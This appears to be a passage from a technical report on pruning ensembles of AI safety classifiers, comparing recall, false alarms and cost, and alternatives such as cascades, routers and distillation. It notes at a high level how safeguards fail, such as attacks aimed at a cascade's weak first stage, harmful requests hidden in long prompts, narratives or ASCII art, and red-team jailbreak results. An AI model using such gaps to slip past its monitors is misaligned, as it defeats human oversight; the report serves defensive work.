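The last column assumes that members run one after another, so it divides the measured speed of one member, 197 prompts per second on an A100 GPU, by the number of members. Running them in parallel would take about as long per prompt as running one member, but would require memory for all of them at once. Larger batches would help little, since going from 64 to 256 prompts per batch raised a member's speed by only 3%.

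Five members achieved 87% of the F1 improvement gained by going from one member to nine, and the last four added only 0.007. Using five members instead of nine cuts parameters by 44% and, because the members are all the same size, computation by about 44% too.

However, BAGEL draws a new random subset for each prompt, so the experiment measures the effect of ensemble size, not pruning to a fixed subset. Nine members can form 126 subsets of five, and drawing one at random for each prompt gives, on average, the mean recall and mean false positive rate of all 126. The score of 0.757 therefore roughly describes a typical subset of five. A subset the operator selected by testing could do better, especially if some members are weak, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

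Random drawing also saves less memory than permanent pruning. BAGEL has to store all nine members, which take up 9.36 GB. The five members used for a single prompt take up 5.20 GB, but the next prompt will usually use different ones. A busy server would probably keep all nine in memory to avoid constant reloading. A fixed subset of five would take up only 5.20 GB, both in storage and in memory.

The error rates are a bigger reason for caution. With five members, BAGEL missed 34.2% of malicious prompts and flagged 30.7% of harmless ones. Hassan and colleagues point out that because almost 80% of the test prompts are malicious, flagging every prompt would score an F1 of 0.886, higher than BAGEL achieved at any size. They also note that at least 19% of the harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, so the false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

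A single, larger classifier gave a better balance of errors. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma missed more malicious prompts (43.1%) but flagged only 6.8% of the harmless ones. Its F1 of 0.717 was lower than BAGEL's, but the average of its recall and the share of harmless prompts it allowed was 0.751, compared with 0.675 for five BAGEL members. BAGEL's results are good evidence that adding similar members brings diminishing returns, but weak evidence that an operator could remove four of nine members from an accurate, varied ensemble with so little loss of performance.

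### Whether one classifier is enough

An operator considering a smaller ensemble should also consider using no ensemble. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) makes this comparison for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which protects the country's public-service chatbots. The test set had 770 harmless prompts from those chatbots, including instructions that look like attacks, and 159 attacks that a language model wrote and refined automatically.

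Five general-purpose language models acted as judges. Each had to identify what the user wanted, assess the possible harm and criticise its own draft verdict before giving a final one. Le and colleagues then combined the judges' scores in a weighted average and tried every combination of two, three and four judges. They chose and tested the weights and threshold by cross-validation. The table shows the best result for each size, with the time of the slowest judge, which is roughly how long the combination would take in parallel:

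| Judges | F1 | Slowest judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | 4.0 s |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4.0 s |
| Those two and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 5.9 s |
| Those three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 5.9 s |

Going from one judge to three raised F1 by 0.021, which is roughly seven or eight fewer errors on the 929 prompts. The real gain is probably smaller, because cross-validation accounted for the choice of weights but not for the choice of the best trio out of ten. Most combinations didn't help. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, only two of the ten trios beat their best pair, and none of the five groups of four beat its best trio.

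Individual scores didn't reliably predict which judges would improve an ensemble. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest F1 of the five, 0.843, but adding it to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini raised their combined score slightly. Adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash to the same pair lowered it.

GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite alone, which took 1.5 seconds per prompt. Its F1 is nearly 0.06 lower than the best trio's, but it returns a verdict in about a quarter of the time, and GovTech pays for one model call instead of three. Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling data offline, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. An operator could therefore use several judges to help label the test batches and still run only one classifier on live traffic.

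The choice of classifier matters far more than its speed. On the same prompts, Meta's small Prompt Guard took 0.04 seconds but caught only 16% of the attacks.

The Singapore result also doesn't rule out gains from a more varied ensemble. All five judges were large language models following the same instructions, so they may have shared many errors. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a text classifier, which differed more from each other, and the pair did clearly better than either alone.

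## What is lost on rare and changed inputs

A test batch reflects the inputs that were common when the operator collected it. A classifier that adds little on that batch may still be the only one that catches a rare kind of harm, and that harm can become common later.

### How overall recall hides a specialist

Under the any-flag rule with fixed thresholds, removing a member turns its unique catches into misses and has no other effect on recall. If harmful items fall into several kinds, the loss is:

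loss in recall = Σ wₖuₖ, summed over all kinds k

Here wₖ is the share of harmful items that belong to kind k, and uₖ is the member's unique-catch rate on that kind. The unique-catch rate depends on what the members can detect, while the share depends only on the mix of inputs in the test. A member with a very high unique-catch rate on a kind that is rare in the test therefore looks almost worthless.

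Suppose a batch has 2,000 harmful items, and 10 of them are requests for help with an unusual type of fraud. A specialist catches 9 of the 10. The other members together catch only one of those 9, and they also miss the tenth. Removing the specialist therefore loses 8 catches, which lowers overall recall by 8/2,000, or 0.4 percentage points. But recall on this type of fraud falls from 90% to 10%. If the fraud later grows to 20% of harmful inputs, removing the specialist lowers overall recall by 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points.

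Suppose a general classifier has 20 unique catches spread over the other 1,990 items. Removing it would lower the catch rate by 1 percentage point, so an operator with room for only one of the two would keep it over the specialist. But the specialist becomes more valuable once the fraud exceeds about 1.2% of harmful inputs.

Stricter statistics don't solve this problem. For eight losses in 2,000 items, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so even a rule that requires confidence that the loss is below one point would approve the removal. Testing more items from the same mix would only make the 0.4-point estimate more precise.

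If the operator records the kind of each item, they can put any future mix into the formula without running a classifier again. In this example, though, the specialist's unique-catch rate of 80% comes from only ten items and has an interval of 49% to 94%, so the loss at a 20% share could be anywhere from 10 to 19 points. The formula also can't account for a kind of harm that was absent from the test, or a familiar request in a new form that the members detect less well.

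### When extra members matter most

Simple arithmetic suggests that ensemble size should matter more for inputs that each member finds hard. The table shows the chance that an ensemble flags a harmful item if its members catch such items independently and equally often:

| Chance that one member catches the item | Rule | Five members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Any flag | 99.0% | 99.97% |
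| 10% | Any flag | 41.0% | 61.3% |
| 60% | Majority vote | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 10% | Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Under the any-flag rule, cutting the ensemble from nine members to five lowers detection by one point on the easy items and 20 on the hard ones. Under a majority vote, the same cut lowers detection by five points on the easy items and raises it slightly on the hard ones, although the ensemble misses nearly all of the hard items either way.

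Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL, the ensemble that averages the scores of randomly drawn small prompt classifiers, on unfamiliar inputs. The classifiers had trained only on single prompts, but the test used 2,400 conversations, in many of which the user approaches a harmful goal through steps that each look innocent. In one version of the test, the classifiers scored the whole conversation as one text, cut off at 512 tokens. In the other, they scored each turn separately, and a flag on any turn flagged the conversation.

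| Scoring | Members drawn | F1 | Misses | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 5 | 0.660 | 10.6% | 74.8% |
| Whole conversation | 9 | 0.704 | 15.5% | 50.8% |
| Turn by turn | 5 | 0.648 | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| Turn by turn | 9 | 0.664 | 18.0% | 59.7% |

Adding the last four members raised F1 by 0.044 on whole conversations, compared with 0.007 on single prompts. The gain on conversations came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the larger ensemble missed more attacks. The five-member ensemble caught more attacks because it flagged most conversations, including three-quarters of the harmless ones. The error rates imply that about 48% of the conversations were malicious, so flagging every one would have given an F1 of about 0.65.

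The larger ensemble separated harmful from harmless conversations better than the five-member one. Its recall and the share of harmless conversations it allowed averaged 0.67, compared with 0.57 for five members. So the last four members seem to have mattered more on unfamiliar inputs than on single prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that they prevented misses. It also didn't separate common kinds of harm from rare ones, so it doesn't show whether pruning reduces detection of rare kinds most.

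A second experiment gives more direct evidence about specialists. Hassan and colleagues trained a tenth member on part of WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts that the other nine had not trained on, and tested the ensemble on 2,210 different prompts from the same collection. A small extra model, the router, chose one member for each prompt. F1 was 0.70 with the original nine members and 0.92 after the researchers added the tenth and retrained the router.

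The test had 2,000 malicious prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.95. Hassan and colleagues don't give the miss rates for this test, but recall can be estimated from the F1 scores because false positives on so few harmless prompts have little effect on them. Whatever the false positive rate was, recall must have been between 54% and 60% before the addition and between 85% and 94% after it. The new member therefore raised recall on these attacks by at least about 25 percentage points.

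An operator who removed the only member trained on such attacks could expect a loss of similar size. The test favoured the new member because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. The gain also shrank when the ensemble averaged the new member's score with those of more members that had not been trained on these attacks.

### How much detection varies by category

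Specialists are worth protecting only if classifiers really do differ from one kind of harm to another. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured this for 24 systems that check prompts, including purpose-built safety classifiers and general language models told to act as judges. The test had 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that five of the systems caught, with 95% intervals in brackets:

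| System | All categories | Hate speech | Self-harm | Cyber | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95 | 85 (77–91) | 91 (84–95) | 99 (95–100) | 93 (86–97) |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 64 (54–73) | 67 (57–75) | 100 (96–100) | 93 (86–97) |
| OpenAI moderation service | 74 | 76 (67–83) | 87 (79–92) | 90 (83–94) | 46 (37–56) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 60 (50–69) | 38 (29–48) | 82 (73–88) | 48 (38–58) |
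| Azure analyze-text | 53 | 90 (83–94) | 90 (83–94) | 7 (3–14) | 13 (8–21) |

Microsoft's Azure service ranked 23rd of the 24 overall but second on hate speech. Its overall score depends almost entirely on the mix of categories in the test. It would catch 91% on a test with equal parts hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, but 15% on one with equal parts cyber, privacy and manipulation.

Waibl and colleagues tested each system alone. A pair that flags a prompt whenever either system does would catch at least as much in each category as its better member. On their figures, GPT-5.2 and the Azure service together would catch at least 90% of the hate speech prompts and at least 90% of the self-harm prompts. Averaged over all 11 categories, the pair's recall would be at least 94.0%, compared with 89.5% for GPT-5.2 alone. Its false positive rate would be at most 2.0%, the sum of the two systems'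 rates.

The second-worst system in the ranking would therefore add at least 4.5 points to one of the better ones. It is guaranteed to add only about half a point to Qwen3Guard, which is already strong on self-harm. Both gains could be larger if the systems miss different prompts within a category.

The intervals in the table are wide, up to about ten points either way. Waibl and colleagues ran the Azure service once and most systems five times, but repeating the same 100 prompts reduces only the error from randomness in a system's answers, not the error from the choice of prompts. On hate speech, a small Mistral model scored 91% and Qwen3Guard 85%, with overlapping intervals. An operator can tell from this data that the Azure service is weak on cyber prompts, but can't rank the leading systems within a category.

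The researchers also listed every case in which a system's rate in one category was at least 20 points below its overall rate. They found 30 such cases among the 494 combinations of system and category in their tests of prompts and responses. They caution that cases close to the cut-off may be due to chance.

### Rules that protect rare kinds of harm

One way to protect rare kinds is to choose the subset with the highest recall in its worst category:

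maximise the smallest recallₖ(S) over all kinds k

This gives the ten fraud items as much influence as the other 1,990 combined, so pruning would keep the specialist. But the worst category is often just the hardest one. In BELLS-O, the systems caught on average 66% of prompts about cheating, plagiarism and spam, the lowest of any category, compared with 91% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator who looked only at the worst category could end up choosing members for how well they detect spam.

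The lowest of several measured rates is also usually below the true lowest rate. If true recall is 90% in all 11 categories and each has 100 test items, the lowest measured recall will be about 85% on average. With ten items each, it will be about 73%. Selection would then tend to favour members that did well on the few items that happened to lower the measured rate. The GermEval ensembles similarly gained on rare classes in internal tests but not on hidden tweets.

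Greedy search can fail with this objective too. Suppose one member catches all fraud, another catches all threats, and neither catches anything else. Each alone has a worst-category recall of zero, so adding either one first brings no gain, even though together they catch everything. In a small ensemble, checking every subset avoids this problem.

Setting a minimum recall for each category allows the operator to treat categories differently:

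maximise recall(S), subject to recallₖ(S) ≥ rₖ for every kind k

The minimum recall rₖ could be 95% for weapons and 60% for spam. The usual limits on false positives and computing still apply. If the full any-flag ensemble misses a minimum at its current thresholds, every subset will miss it too, so it may be more practical to limit how far recall can fall below the full ensemble's.

Most of the work is in labelling examples. To show with 95% confidence that removing a member lowers the detection rate by less than 5 percentage points in every one of 11 categories, the operator needs at least 106 labelled harmful examples per category, or 1,166 in total, and the remaining members must catch every example that the removed member catches.

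If examples are too scarce for that, the operator can decide in advance to keep a specialist, whatever its measured value. The specialist then uses computing power and adds false alarms for as long as it runs. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the rare fraud makes up 0.5% of harmful prompts, as in the test. A million prompts then contain about five fraud requests, four of which only the specialist catches. If it also adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, it flags about 1,000 harmless prompts, or 250 for each unique catch. If the fraud grows to 20% of harmful prompts, the specialist makes about 160 unique catches, with roughly six false alarms for each.

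Whether 250 false alarms are worth one catch depends on how serious the harm is. They might be worth it to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent an insult.

A protected specialist also needs a test on harmless items from its own field. Waibl and colleagues disguised prompts in several ways, including as ASCII art, which draws letters out of keyboard characters. The median detection rate for harmful ASCII art prompts was 12%. Two detectors caught 100% and 90% of them, but also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless ASCII art prompts, so they were detecting ASCII art rather than harm. An operator could accept this while almost nobody sends harmless ASCII art, but it would become a problem if many users started to.

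### Pruning with a shift in mind

Some researchers have tried to choose members for inputs that differ from the labelled test data. Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Ensemble Pruning for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, did so for image classifiers. Their method keeps a fixed number of models, K, and uses labelled examples from familiar data along with unlabelled examples from the new data. It looks for the subset that minimises:

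zᵀGz + λzᵀWz

Each entry of z is 1 for a model the operator keeps and 0 for one the operator drops. The matrix G is computed from the labelled data and records how often each model is wrong and how often each pair is wrong together. The matrix W is computed from the new inputs and records how similarly the outputs of each pair of models respond to small changes in the models' parameters. λ sets the weight given to this similarity. The first term therefore favours accurate models that make different errors on familiar data, and the second favours models that behave differently from one another on the new data.

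The experiments held out one source of photos at a time, trained models on the remaining sources and tested them on the one left out. In one data set the sources were four image collections, and in the other they were wildlife cameras at four locations. The table gives average accuracy for ensembles that average the models' outputs:

| Models kept | Image collections | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|
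| All | 78.7% | 49.4% |
| Greedy selection on familiar data | 78.9% | 48.8% |
| Qiao and Peng's method | 79.5% | 50.5% |

Ordinary greedy selection was barely better than keeping every model on one data set and slightly worse on the other. Qiao and Peng also compared six pruning methods that use only familiar data, this time on models merged into one by averaging their parameters. In 11 of the 12 results, pruning did worse than keeping all the models. Merging models is different from combining their verdicts, but the results suggest that a subset chosen on familiar data often does worse than the full set on new data.

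The shift-aware method improves results by about one point, while results at a single camera location varied by up to 1.6 points between runs. It would also be hard to apply to a safety ensemble. The operator would need a sample of the new inputs, which exists only after the change has begun, and access to each model's parameters, which commercial services don't provide. The method also assumes that models accurate on familiar data will tend to be accurate on new data.

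In *Ensemble Pruning for OOD Generalization*, Merrill questions that assumption, citing earlier work in which the two kinds of accuracy were only weakly or even inversely related. Merrill looked for a better guide among more than 10,000 measures that an operator could compute from familiar data. Some were ordinary accuracy scores. Others scored an ensemble within each cluster of the data, which is related to selecting by the worst category but needs no category labels.

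For each of four data sets, Merrill trained 10,000 decision trees and drew 10,000 random ensembles of 100 trees each. The ensembles were then tested on new data from a different group of people, such as voters in another region or patients of other ethnicities. On average, 12% of the 25 ensembles ranked highest by the best measure were among the true top 25 on the new data, compared with 0.25% expected by chance.

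That is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure's top 25 averaged only about the 49th percentile, no better than a random draw. The measure was also the best of more than 10,000 tried on the same four data sets, so the winner's curse applies to it too. On two of the data sets, very few of the random ensembles beat the full pool of trees, which suggests that pruning often could not help much there.

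Two related papers combine models to handle changed inputs but don't focus on pruning. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (Chen, 2023) improves accuracy by using varied models, not only the strongest. *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning* (Qiao, Chen and Peng) learns weights for the ensemble's members without using any of the new data. These weights are meant to keep working when the inputs change.

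### A guarantee for familiar inputs

Yajima and Matsui (2026), in *PINE*, prune ensembles of decision trees so that the smaller ensemble provably gives the same verdicts as the full one on ordinary inputs.

The method scores any input by how unusual it is compared with the training data. It sorts the scores of n separate calibration items from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cutoff. If future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration items, at least a share 1 − α of them should score at or below the cutoff.

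Next, the method finds the fewest trees that reproduce the full ensemble's verdicts on a set of examples. A solver then searches for any input within the cutoff on which the pruned and full ensembles disagree. If it finds one, the method adds it to the examples and prunes again. When no such input remains, the pruned ensemble matches the full one on a future input with probability at least 1 − α.

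Across 12 data sets and ensembles of 30 trees, PINE removed 45% of the trees on average with α at 0.05, and 68% with α at 0.8. The pruned ensembles gave the original verdict on more than 99% of test items, far more than the guarantee requires when α is 0.8. An older method that guarantees the same verdict on every possible input usually has to keep more trees. On one medical data set, the older method removed 17% of the trees, while PINE with α at 0.2 removed 30% and changed no verdicts on the test items.

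The extra savings come from ignoring unusual inputs. Many of these were impossible in these data, such as a criminal record with both no prior offences and more than three. In a safety ensemble, unusual inputs often matter most. If α is 0.05 and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, every harmful prompt could lie in the unprotected 5% without violating the guarantee.

An operator could reduce this risk by calibrating the cutoff separately on each kind of harmful item. But with only ten examples of a given kind and α at 0.05, the formula sets the cutoff at the 11th score, which doesn't exist. Yajima and Matsui set the cutoff to infinity in that case, so the two ensembles would have to agree on every possible input. At this α, the operator needs at least 19 examples of each kind before any input can be excluded from that requirement.

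Yajima and Matsui note that the guarantee may weaken if the distribution of inputs changes. Attackers can make such a change more likely because they can study a fixed set of classifiers and adapt their prompts to it. Like PACE, which also prunes tree ensembles, the method preserves the full ensemble's mistakes. It relies on decision trees dividing all possible inputs into a finite number of regions that a solver can search, which isn't practical for the language models in most safety ensembles. Even with trees, it removed at most 1% of them on half the data sets when each tree was five levels deep.

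### When removing a member helps

Keeping every member isn't always safer when inputs change. Qiao and Peng averaged the parameters of ten image models and found that removing one of the models could raise accuracy on new data. They identified that model in hindsight, so the result shows that harmful members exist but not that an operator could have found them in advance.

Weak members of an ensemble can outvote a good one. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a separate detector for text from each of 13 language models. On news articles, the detectors averaged 94% accuracy when tested on text from the model they had trained on. But when all the detectors voted on a mixture of human and GPT-4 text, the vote's accuracy was barely above chance, at 50.6%.

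One of the detectors was trained on GPT-4's text, and the detector for GPT-3 also did well on it. Most of the others did not, and they outvoted these two. Averaging the detectors' scores gave the same result, 50.5%. Removing weak detectors could have helped on GPT-4's text, but it would probably have reduced accuracy on the text those detectors classified best. A single detector that Pu and colleagues trained on text from all 13 models did better, and was right 88% of the time on the same mixture.

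Under the any-flag rule, weak members can't outvote a specialist, but they can still raise false alarms when harmless inputs change. Waibl and colleagues tested PIGuard, a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system processes. On two sets of injection data, PIGuard caught 92% of the attacks and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless items, so an operator testing on such data would keep it. But it flagged 58.5% of harmless requests presented in the style of a jailbreak. If many users began sending role-play or oddly formatted requests, an any-flag ensemble containing PIGuard would block a large share of them, regardless of its other members.

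A sudden rise in the number of items that only one member flags could mean that the member is a specialist detecting the attack it was kept for, or that it has started flagging harmless text. The operator can find out which by having people label a sample of those items before deciding whether to remove the member.

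## Alternatives to removing members permanently

A pruned member doesn't run on any future input, including rare attacks it could have caught. Cascades and routing keep more members available but run them only on some inputs. Distillation trains one new model on the ensemble's classifications and uses it in place of the ensemble.

| Method | Runs on every input | Runs on some inputs | Main way it fails |
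|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The kept members | Nothing | Harm that only a removed member detects gets through |
| Cascade | A cheap first stage | A costlier second stage | Harm that the first stage passes gets no second check |
| Routing | A router | The members it picks | The router picks the wrong members |
| Distillation | The new model | Nothing | The new model copies the ensemble's mistakes and may not learn rare cases |

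### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every input and escalates some of them to a more expensive one. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs per input of the two stages and f the share of inputs that the first stage escalates. On N inputs, the first stage costs Nc₁ and the second costs fNc₂, so the average cost per input is:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measure f on harmless inputs only, because they assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of traffic. A cascade takes less compute than running the second stage on every input if c₁ is less than (1 − f)c₂.

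In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so reducing its compute could save far more than lowering the escalation rate.

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe as its first stage, which takes almost no compute. The probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to refuse. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic,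 and the system would have refused 0.05%.

The cascade used about 40 times less computation than an earlier design, in which a single language model checked every exchange. Part of that reduction came from updating the language model and its software, which had already cut its computation by a factor of three. The remaining factor of about 14 is close to what the formula predicts. If the first stage used no computation and escalated 5.5% of traffic, total computation would fall by a factor of 1/0.055, or about 18.

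Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack drew answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems tested. But because it is based on a single event, its 95% interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates of the other three systems. The test is therefore better evidence that the cascade saved computation without an obvious loss of robustness than that it increased robustness.

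A cascade can miss harmful inputs because its second stage processes only what the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful inputs and the second flags 90% of those, recall is 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 95%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by looking for prompts that evade only the weaker first-stage model. In their tests, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone because the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks, but those tests didn't include attacks aimed directly at the first stage.

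An operator who moves a specialist to the second stage may still lose some of its unique catches. For example, if the first stage gives an unusual type of fraud low scores, the fraud specialist never receives it. Before making the change, the operator can use the stored test scores to count how many of the specialist's unique catches the first stage would have escalated.

A first stage can also block the clearest cases itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error rate was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. The error bars overlap,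 so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the cascade uses much less computation than Flash alone.

The same study shows that a first stage can miss many more attacks when the inputs change. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of attacks placed in very long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives, while Flash missed 21%. A cascade can catch the extra attacks the probe missed only if their probe scores fall between the two thresholds.

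Escalating uncertain inputs works only if a classifier's confidence reflects how often it is right. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models and found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 6 to 28 percentage points. Rescaling the confidence scores reduced most gaps to less than 2.5 points. A cascade from a model with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion then came within one point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to model size, running the small model on every input accounts for 25% of the larger model's cost, and the remaining 20% implies that about one input in five was escalated.

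### Routing

A router chooses which members to run on each input. Hassan and colleagues added a router to BAGEL, their ensemble of nine small prompt classifiers. The router, a language model with 66 million parameters, picks one member for each prompt, and BAGEL draws the others at random.

With three members, the router raised F1 from 0.740 to 0.772, slightly above the 0.764 of all nine members together. This small advantage could be luck, especially since three was the best of nine ensemble sizes on the same test set. The router and three members have 324 million parameters, 58% fewer than the full ensemble, but the operator still has to store all nine members, as with random drawing. This setup also still had high error rates, missing 32.5% of malicious prompts and flagging 28.8% of harmless ones.

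Hassan and colleagues trained the router to predict which member's training data a prompt most resembles. That member won't necessarily classify the prompt correctly, and a new kind of attack may resemble none of the training data. The randomly drawn members offer some protection against a bad choice by the router.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained a router on the actual errors of two Llama Guard models. The small model, with 1 billion parameters, processes every input. The router reads the small model's internal activations and calls the 8-billion-parameter model when it predicts that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Unlike an ordinary cascade, this can catch a harmful input that the small model confidently passes as safe.

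A perfect router would do very well, as these results on one test set show:

| Models used | F1 | Inputs sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.670 | 0% |
| Large model only | 0.705 | 100% |
| Both, with a perfect router | 0.810 | 5.1% |

The perfect router beats the large model because it keeps the small model's verdict wherever only the small model is right. This requires the correct labels, so no operator could run it. The real router averaged an F1 of 0.50 across six benchmarks at identifying the inputs that needed the large model, compared with 0.35 for a simpler rule that called the large model whenever the small one was uncertain. With the real router, the system was about as accurate as the large model and had less delay, but its accuracy was not close to the perfect router's.

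Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much routing errors can cost:

average loss ≤ perfect router's average loss + M√P

P is the share of inputs that the router sends to the wrong model, and M measures how much the two models' losses typically differ. Because of the square root, cutting P to a quarter of its value only halves the limit. P could also rise sharply if inputs change from those the router was trained on.

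A router can fail more completely if it is allowed to select no members. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* describes RouteGuard, which has five specialists with 0.6 billion parameters each. If its router selects none of them, the system passes the input as safe, so a routing error can have the same effect as a first-stage miss in a cascade.

RouteGuard's results also show that routing doesn't always save computation. With an 8-billion-parameter router, it scored an F1 of 91.5 on unsafe items, compared with 91.3 for a single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model of the same size. The router alone takes about as much computation to run as that single model. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored 88.7, below the 89.8 of a single Qwen3Guard model of that size. RouteGuard did better at naming the type of harm, particularly on data from new sources, so it may suit an operator who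 needs those categories.

The right comparison for a router is a fixed choice that the operator could have made. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares fixed models with routers that choose among models for answering users, not among safety classifiers. The test requests came from categories of harm that were absent from training. A router never beat the best fixed model when that model was chosen using the test labels. Compared with a fixed model chosen on the training data, the router reduced the rate of harmful answers by an average of 0.7 percentage points with two models available and 3.1 points with 44. But the median difference was zero, because the router usually sent every test request to the same model as the fixed choice.

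An operator comparing a router with a pruned ensemble should choose the ensemble's members without using the test labels, and should test both methods on kinds of harm that neither was trained on. If the router does better only on familiar inputs, it may not be worth the extra complexity.

### Distillation

The ensemble's verdicts on a large set of inputs serve as training labels for the new model, called the student, so the inputs don't need human labels. At the $30.96 per million prompts calculated earlier for five classifiers, labelling 97,000 prompts would cost about $3. Paying three people 10 cents each per prompt would cost $29,100.

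da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, did this with one teacher instead of an ensemble. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories of harm, then trained several small students on the labels. They tested the students on 6,361 separately labelled items.

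The students did about as well as the teacher on adversarial prompts, but the teacher was still better on a set of plainly worded ones. The smallest student that generates text flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher. The test had about 600 harmless prompts, so the difference is roughly six prompts and could easily be chance. The gain in speed was clearer. A different student, a small encoder, took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, while large guard models can take seconds.

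A student model can't learn a kind of harm that is missing from its training inputs, even if the ensemble contains an excellent specialist for it. It may also fail to learn rare harms when common ones dominate the data. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that rebalancing the categories was the only training choice that made a decisive difference. Even after rebalancing, the self-harm category had few training examples because self-harm was so scarce in the public data.

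A second problem is that the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. The Llama Guard teacher had the highest macro-F1 of the candidates tested, but that was only 0.517 on the seven-category task. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) argues that a single teacher passes on its blind spots, while averaging several teachers can cancel uncorrelated errors. This helps less when the teachers share errors, as safety classifiers often do. Averaging can also dilute a specialist's prediction in the training labels, as it does in a running ensemble.

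Assigning each training example to one suitable teacher avoids that dilution. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained by a safety teacher and six experts in other tasks. A routing rule sends risk-assessment examples to the safety teacher and the rest to the relevant expert. The model first learns from the teachers' recorded answers, then from their feedback on its own answers. Routing happens only during training, so the model doesn't have to call the experts when it is in use. For a safety ensemble, an operator could use the fraud specialist's verdicts to label fraud examples and other members' verdicts to label the rest.

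Distillation makes later changes harder than pruning does. If a new attack gets past a pruned ensemble, the operator can switch a removed member back on. A distilled model has no members to restore, so the operator has to retrain it or run another classifier beside it. An operator who keeps the original ensemble in storage can do either.

### Monitoring with removed members

After pruning, an operator can keep running the removed members on a random sample of live traffic without letting their verdicts affect users. People then review the items that a removed member flags but the pruned ensemble passes, and decide which are harmful. Each harmful one is a miss that the removed member would have prevented, at least if the ensemble flags an item whenever any member does.

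Suppose users send a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, which makes 100 attacks a day. A 1% sample contains 10,000 prompts but only about one attack, and on 37% of days it contains none. If the pruned ensemble catches 90% of attacks, a missed attack enters the sample about once every ten days. However common attacks are, a 1% sample contains on average only 1% of the misses.

A larger sample is often affordable. In the earlier cost example, removing two classifiers saved $21.22 per million prompts. At a million prompts a day, running those two on a 1% sample costs 21 cents a day, and a 10% sample costs $2.12. If they also flag 0.1% of the harmless prompts that the pruned ensemble passes, reviewers of the 10% sample would see about 100 false alarms a day, which cost $10 to review at 10 cents each. But if the removed classifiers cost $1,000 per million prompts, running them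 on a 10% sample would cost $100 a day.

The operator should decide in advance how many confirmed cases will trigger a new test. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss each one as an exception. The test results provide a baseline by showing how many unique catches the operator accepted losing. In the earlier fraud example, the specialist was the only member to catch 0.4% of harmful inputs. With 100 attacks a day, a 1% sample should contain one of its unique catches about every eight months.

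If the fraud then grows to 20% of attacks, the pruned ensemble misses 16 attacks a day that the specialist would have caught. The table shows how two triggers would work. The false-trigger column gives the chance of reaching the trigger within 30 days if nothing has changed.

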